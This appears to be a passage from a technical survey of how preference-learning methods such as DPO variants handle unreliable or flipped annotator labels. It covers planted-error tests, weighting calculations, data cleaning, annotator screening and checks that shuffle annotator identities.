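Another option is to model groups of annotators separately. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) describes a method that clusters annotators by how they label and only afterwards compares the clusters with demographic information. Grouping annotators by demographics from the start can put those who disagree into the same group. Once the groups are known, measuring each annotator's reliability against their own group raises the minority annotator's η from 0.68 to 0.95 and leaves the random annotator's at 0.68.

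Splitting annotators into groups leaves less data for each model, and the team must still decide what to do when the groups want different things. Jury learning, a method Coyne discusses, makes that decision explicit. It predicts how each annotator would label a new example and lets the developer choose which people or groups decide, and in what proportion.

The most cautious option is to use flip models only for questions with checkable answers, such as whether a calculation is correct or a response obeys a word limit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes a similar distinction by filtering out logically inconsistent labels as errors and modelling the remaining disagreement. But it models disagreement about degree, such as when one annotator rates two responses "good" and "normal" and another rates them "good" and "bad". It doesn't cover people who prefer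 opposite responses.

Many datasets ask only which response is better overall, which mixes facts with taste. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the usual reliability parameter is a single number for all contexts, although someone can be accurate about facts and unusual in matters of style. A practical compromise is to estimate each annotator's error rate from questions with checkable answers and use it for the other comparisons. The annotator with minority preferences would keep a reliability of about 0.95, and the one who makes random errors would get 0.68. This method may understate errors on long or difficult responses, but it doesn't penalise annotators for preferring shorter answers.

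## Checking whether a correction reaches the unreliable annotators

A correction can improve a language model without reducing the influence of the people who made the errors. For instance, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO had nearly equal win rates, although only RW-DPO concentrated its correction on flipped labels. To find out whether a method discounts unreliable annotators, a team has to measure their influence directly, which is easiest if the team creates those annotators itself.

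### A test with planted errors

The test needs a preference dataset that records who gave each label. It also needs a separate set of about 1,000 comparisons with trustworthy answers, which the team must not use for training or tuning. The answers can come from checkable questions or careful discussion. With that many comparisons, an accuracy near 75% is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way.

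1. Choose annotators at random until they account for a fifth of the labels. Flip 45% of their labels and 5% of everyone else's, which flips 13% overall.
2. Make a second copy of the dataset with the same 13% of flips spread evenly over all annotators, and keep a third copy unaltered.
3. Train on each copy with plain DPO, with a loss that uses one flip rate, and with the method under test.
4. During training, add up the sizes of the gradient weights on each annotator's labels and divide by the number of labels. Compare the planted bad annotators with the others.
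5. Report accuracy on the clean comparisons and the win rate separately from these weights.
6. Repeat the test with errors that follow a feature. For example, make the bad annotators pick the longer response on 90% of comparisons, which reverses about 45% of their labels if length is unrelated to quality.

The first two copies contain the same number of wrong labels, so a loss with a single flip rate should do about equally well on both. If a per-annotator method also does no better on the first copy than on the second, it isn't benefiting from the annotator identities. Real annotators already make errors, so their final flip rates differ from the planted ones. For example, an annotator with a flip rate of 10% ends up at 46% after the test flips 45% of their labels.

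The unaltered copy shows how much error a correction adds when there are few flipped labels to correct. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with no flipped labels, the relative error in the estimated preferences was 0.16 for DPO and 0.18 for RW-DPO, but 0.31 for the mixture likelihood and 0.45 for rDPO.

Repeating the check with flips that depend on a feature matters because random flips are the easier case. In the same simulations, random flips left the learned preference direction an average of 22° from the true one under both DPO and RW-DPO. When the flips depended on an unrelated feature, the angle rose to 34° for DPO and 32° for RW-DPO, compared with 9° for training on corrected labels. None of the corrections compared came close to undoing the effect of these flips.

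An average improvement also doesn't show which annotators benefit. Raj's PEBS, designed to adjust rewards to how each annotator uses the rating scale, lowered the loss on held-out preference pairs by 5.7% on average. The median change was close to zero because a minority of unusual annotators accounted for the gain.

### Which published tests plant errors by annotator

Most published tests of these methods flip labels without regard to who gave them.

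| Test | Planted errors | Differ by annotator? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues (rDPO) | Random flips | No | Model quality |
| Luo and colleagues (RW-DPO), language model | Random flips | No | Model quality and where the correction went |
| Cho and colleagues (PLC-DPO) | Random flips and flips on hard pairs | No | Model quality and how well scores identified flips |
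| Xu and colleagues (FA-DPO) | Flips that depend on features such as length | No | Model quality |
| Cao and colleagues (RE-PO), controlled runs | Random flips | Yes | Estimated reliabilities |
| Hosseini and colleagues (TriTrust-PBRL) | Random and reversed annotators | Yes | Quality of agents in simulated control tasks |
| Ghiasvand and colleagues (REALM) | Annotators with different accuracies | Yes | Estimated reliabilities and accuracy on questions with fixed answers |

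None of these studies trains a language model on preferences from annotators with different error rates and reports both the weight on each annotator's labels and the quality of the resulting model. RE-PO's recovery experiment comes closest, but Cao and colleagues used it to check the estimates and measured model quality on other data. They also did not repeat it with errors that depended on a feature. The evidence that per-annotator methods work on language-model preferences therefore comes from separate experiments, some testing how the methods treat each annotator and others testing model quality.

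### What ignoring identity costs

A short calculation shows how much a team can gain from knowing who gave each label. When two responses differ by a small score gap d, the logistic function is approximately 1/2 + d/4. An annotator with flip rate ε then records a preference for the better response with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)d/4

Flipping labels at a rate ε multiplies the signal by 1 − 2ε, while the random variation stays close to that of a coin toss. Since the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the signal, each label is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one. That is 81% at a flip rate of 5%, 64% at 10% and 1% at 45%.

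If label i has signal aᵢ = 1 − 2εᵢ and the training method gives it weight wᵢ, the whole set is worth

(Σwᵢaᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

clean labels. The best weights are proportional to aᵢ, so an annotator with a flip rate of 45% should have one ninth of the weight per label of an annotator with a flip rate of 5%. The mixture likelihood gives exactly these weights at a margin of zero if it uses each annotator's own flip rate.

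The table applies the formula to three sets of 100 labels. The last is the earlier example of a careful and a careless annotator.

| Use of the labels | 80 with 5% flips, 20 with 45% | 80 with 5% flips, 20 with 90% | 50 with 2% flips, 50 with 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 55 | 31 | 46 |
| Dropping the worse group | 65 | 65 | 46 |
| Ideal weights | 65 | 78 | 54 |

In the first set, dropping the bad annotators is worth 64.8 clean labels and ideal weighting is worth 65.0, so simple removal gives nearly all the benefit. In the second, the bad annotators' labels are reversed 90% of the time, which makes them informative, but only to a method that flips them. In the third, dropping the careless annotator loses as much information as it saves, and only weighting helps.

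cDPO and rDPO with one ε stay at the equal-weights figure. At a margin of zero, with ε = 0.13, cDPO gives every label in the first set a gradient weight of 0.37 and rDPO gives every label 0.68. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes the size of the training step but not the balance between annotators. The mixture likelihood with one ε has the same limitation until the model has learned margins large enough to make some labels implausible.

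The simulations by Luo and colleagues are consistent with this. With random flips, rDPO had a much lower relative error than DPO, but the average angle between the learned and true directions was 22° for both, so rDPO corrected the size of the scores without learning any more about which responses were better.

The possible gain from ideal weights over equal weights is the variance of 1 − 2ε across labels divided by the square of its mean. In the first set this is 19%. If annotators' flip rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the gain is only 1.6%, and errors in the estimated reliabilities could easily cancel it. An average of 15% with a standard deviation of 10 points gives 8%. Modelling each annotator is therefore useful mainly when a few people are much less accurate than the rest or tend to reverse their labels.

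These figures are for close comparisons with independent errors. Annotator identity matters more on obvious comparisons. At a score gap of 3, a label with a 5% flip rate carries 44% of a clean label's information about the size of the gap, and a label with a 45% flip rate carries about 0.2%.

### Screening and removing annotators

Developers usually try to deal with unreliable annotators before training. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists the common methods: checks by experts or AI, tasks with known answers, measures of agreement, and contracts based on comparing one annotator's work with another's. In its work on following instructions, for example, OpenAI screened applicants by comparing their judgements with the researchers' own.

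By this calculation, dropping one annotator among many helps only if that person's 1 − 2ε is less than about half the average of the others. That threshold corresponds to a flip rate of about 27% if the others flip 5% of labels, and about 32% if they flip 15%. If a careless annotator's flip rate is below the threshold, their labels are still worth keeping at full weight.

Thirty questions with obvious answers are enough to identify most annotators with high flip rates. Removing anyone who gets seven or more wrong would catch 98% of annotators with a flip rate of 40% and 84% of those with a flip rate of 30%. It would also wrongly remove about 3% of those with a flip rate of 10%.

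Ordinary comparisons make a much worse test, because annotators lose marks for disagreeing on close calls. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of one kind of summary comparison, so a pass mark of 80% on that material would have excluded some of them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) makes the more general point that differences between annotators make traditional quality checks difficult when there is no true label.

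There is little evidence that removing annotators with low agreement improves a model. OpenAI's summarisation team tried it, and their reward model did not become more accurate. The calculation predicts this result if few of the removed annotators had flip rates near 30% and their low agreement came mostly from closely matched summaries or different tastes.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who passed attention checks and answered clear questions consistently still contradicted themselves elsewhere, so a screening test would not have excluded them. The researchers leave open whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model.

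### Cleaning the data compared with a robust loss

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets and trained Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data with DPO, rDPO and six other losses. Their best method, VoteMaj-R, removes a comparison if more than half of six public reward models score the rejected response above the chosen one. The table shows the average score a seventh reward model gave the trained models' responses. Scores are comparable only within a column.

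| Training | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original data | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| DPO, majority of six models: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| DPO, majority of six models: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| DPO, GPT-4o: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| DPO, GPT-4o: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| DPO, 6,000 most complex prompts only | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
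| rDPO, original data | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| rDPO, majority of six models: remove | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

Removing suspect comparisons worked better than flipping their labels on all four datasets, with either kind of judge. Relabelling by GPT-4o alone produced a worse model than no cleaning on every dataset. rDPO on the original data scored below plain DPO every time. Cleaning the data improved rDPO, but it still scored below DPO on uncleaned data.

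The comparison isn't quite fair to robust losses, although filtering appears to be clearly better. Yeh and Li first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses and then applied the preference loss. Cleaning changed the data for both stages, whereas rDPO could correct only the second. rDPO's results also depend heavily on ε, so a different setting might have narrowed the gap. And training on comparisons where reward models agree will tend to produce responses that another reward model scores highly.

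The filter for complex prompts counts the topics and requests in a prompt without using the labels, yet it raised the score substantially on two datasets and slightly on a third. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that the six models had rejected, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Much of the benefit of removal may therefore come from discarding uninformative prompts. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without verified labels, their benchmark can't show how many errors a method catches or how many correct labels it discards. The benchmark also doesn't use annotator identities.

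RGPO, which estimates each annotator's reliability from repeated labels, allows a comparison on data with real identities. On MultiPref with Llama 3, Huang and colleagues measured these win rates:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO's agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
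| RGPO's estimated answers only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

On Arena-Hard, removing the labels that annotators had marked as least confident gave about half of RGPO's gain, nearly as much as using the estimated answers alone. Weighting comparisons by agreement gave no gain without the estimated answers. Asking annotators how confident they are adds almost no work, so any reliability method should have to beat this filter.

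### A second label or a new comparison

Measuring error requires repeated labels, but for training it is usually better to label new pairs. On close comparisons, a second independent label on the same pair is as useful as a label on a new pair, but the new pair also covers a new prompt. In the Crowd-BT simulations, 4,000 labels ordered far more items correctly when each went to a different pair.

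Combining repeated labels by majority vote discards information. On a close comparison, the majority of three labels is worth only 2.25 labels, because a 2–1 vote counts the same as a 3–0 vote. Training on all three separately keeps their full value. If the training code needs a single label, the team can buy the third only when the first two disagree. This gives the same majority label and reduces the average number bought from 3 to about 2.5.

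Relabelling suspicious comparisons is more efficient than relabelling at random, but may still be less efficient than labelling new ones. With 10% random flips, RW-DPO flagged 13% of comparisons, and 24% of those were flipped. In a dataset of 20,000, that means 2,600 comparisons to check. If careful annotators corrected every flip among them, the dataset would gain the equivalent of about 2,100 clean labels, or 0.8 for each label checked. If they instead labelled 2,600 new comparisons without error, each would add the equivalent of about 0.96 clean labels.

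Replacing the flagged labels with new ones from annotators who also have a 10% flip rate would gain less than 0.5 per label, so the old label is worth keeping alongside the new one. These figures again apply to close comparisons and understate the harm from a flipped label on an obvious one. Relabelling also makes more sense when prompts are scarce or when the team needs a clean test set anyway.

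### Shuffling annotator identities

If a per-annotator method works because it tracks who gave each label, it should stop working when the names are wrong. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) provides a template for this check in a study of how annotators explain their labels. For each item, the researchers kept the labels and explanations fixed and randomly swapped the annotators' names among them, repeating this 5,000 times. In one dataset, VariErr, the real names explained about six times as much variation in explanation style as the shuffled names.

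The same procedure works for a preference dataset such as MultiPref, which has four labels per comparison. Shuffling the four names within each comparison preserves its votes and the set of comparisons each person labelled, and breaks only the link between people and their choices. With one label per comparison, the team has to shuffle names between comparisons instead, preferably within the same topic and language.

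Most of the check takes little compute. With the language model's margins held fixed, a team can re-estimate every reliability for hundreds of shuffles of the annotator identities and compare the spread with that of the real estimates. It then needs to retrain the language model on only a few shuffled copies of the data. If the gain over DPO remains after shuffling, it came from something that doesn't depend on identity, such as a well-chosen overall flip rate. RE-PO's gains on MultiPref have not yet been checked this way.

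*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses this control in a related experiment on preferences. It splits a reward model into a part that all users share and an adjustment for each user, then predicts each user's choices with that user's own adjustment and with another user's. Using the user's own adjustment raised accuracy by 40 percentage points on artificial data with planted individual preferences, but made no difference on two real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment.

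On Community Alignment, the method beat the original reward model by 3 points, which would have looked like successful personalisation without this check. Setting every individual adjustment to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so nearly all the gain came from the shared part. Too little data alone doesn't explain this null result. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference signal to PRISM, the method found it and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, though it could still have missed weaker or more complicated individual preferences.

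The experiment concerned people's preferences rather than how often they make mistakes, but a reliability method could fail in the same way. Passing the check doesn't prove that a method works either. If the gain disappears when the annotators' names are shuffled, the method is using identity, but it could be using it to discount a minority's preferences.

### Warning signs during training

When the estimated reliabilities are close together, the method has little basis for treating annotators differently. If they spread no more widely than estimates made after shuffling the annotators' names, the differences are probably sampling noise, and one flip rate for everyone would work as well. Estimates that change with the model are also a bad sign, because a person's error rate can't depend on which model someone later trains. On MultiPref, RE-PO's estimates for the same 227 people were generally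 closer together with Llama 3 than with Mistral.

When annotators' estimated reliability varies with topic or language, the differences often reflect which comparisons each annotator was given. Huang and colleagues argue that RGPO avoids penalising annotators for ambiguous comparisons because it estimates the true answers alongside reliability, but apart from allowing ties, its model has no term for difficulty. A team can check whether the comparisons are responsible by estimating each annotator's reliability separately for each topic. If everyone's estimate is lower on the same topics, the comparisons are causing the drop.

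A label's position in a list can mislead in the same way. RGPO used list positions in place of annotator names in HelpSteer2, and the first three positions had higher and less variable scores than the others. This difference may reflect the comparisons rather than the annotators.

Someone should read the labels that the method discounts most. In one example from Cao and colleagues, the prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14. The preferred response gave the right number and then went on to a series of unrelated problems, while the rejected one gave the same number with a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 4% chance that this label was right, which seems fair. But hand-picked examples don't show how often a method is wrong. A better check is to mix 50 randomly chosen discounted labels with 50 that kept their full weight, and have a careful reader judge them all without knowing which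 are which.
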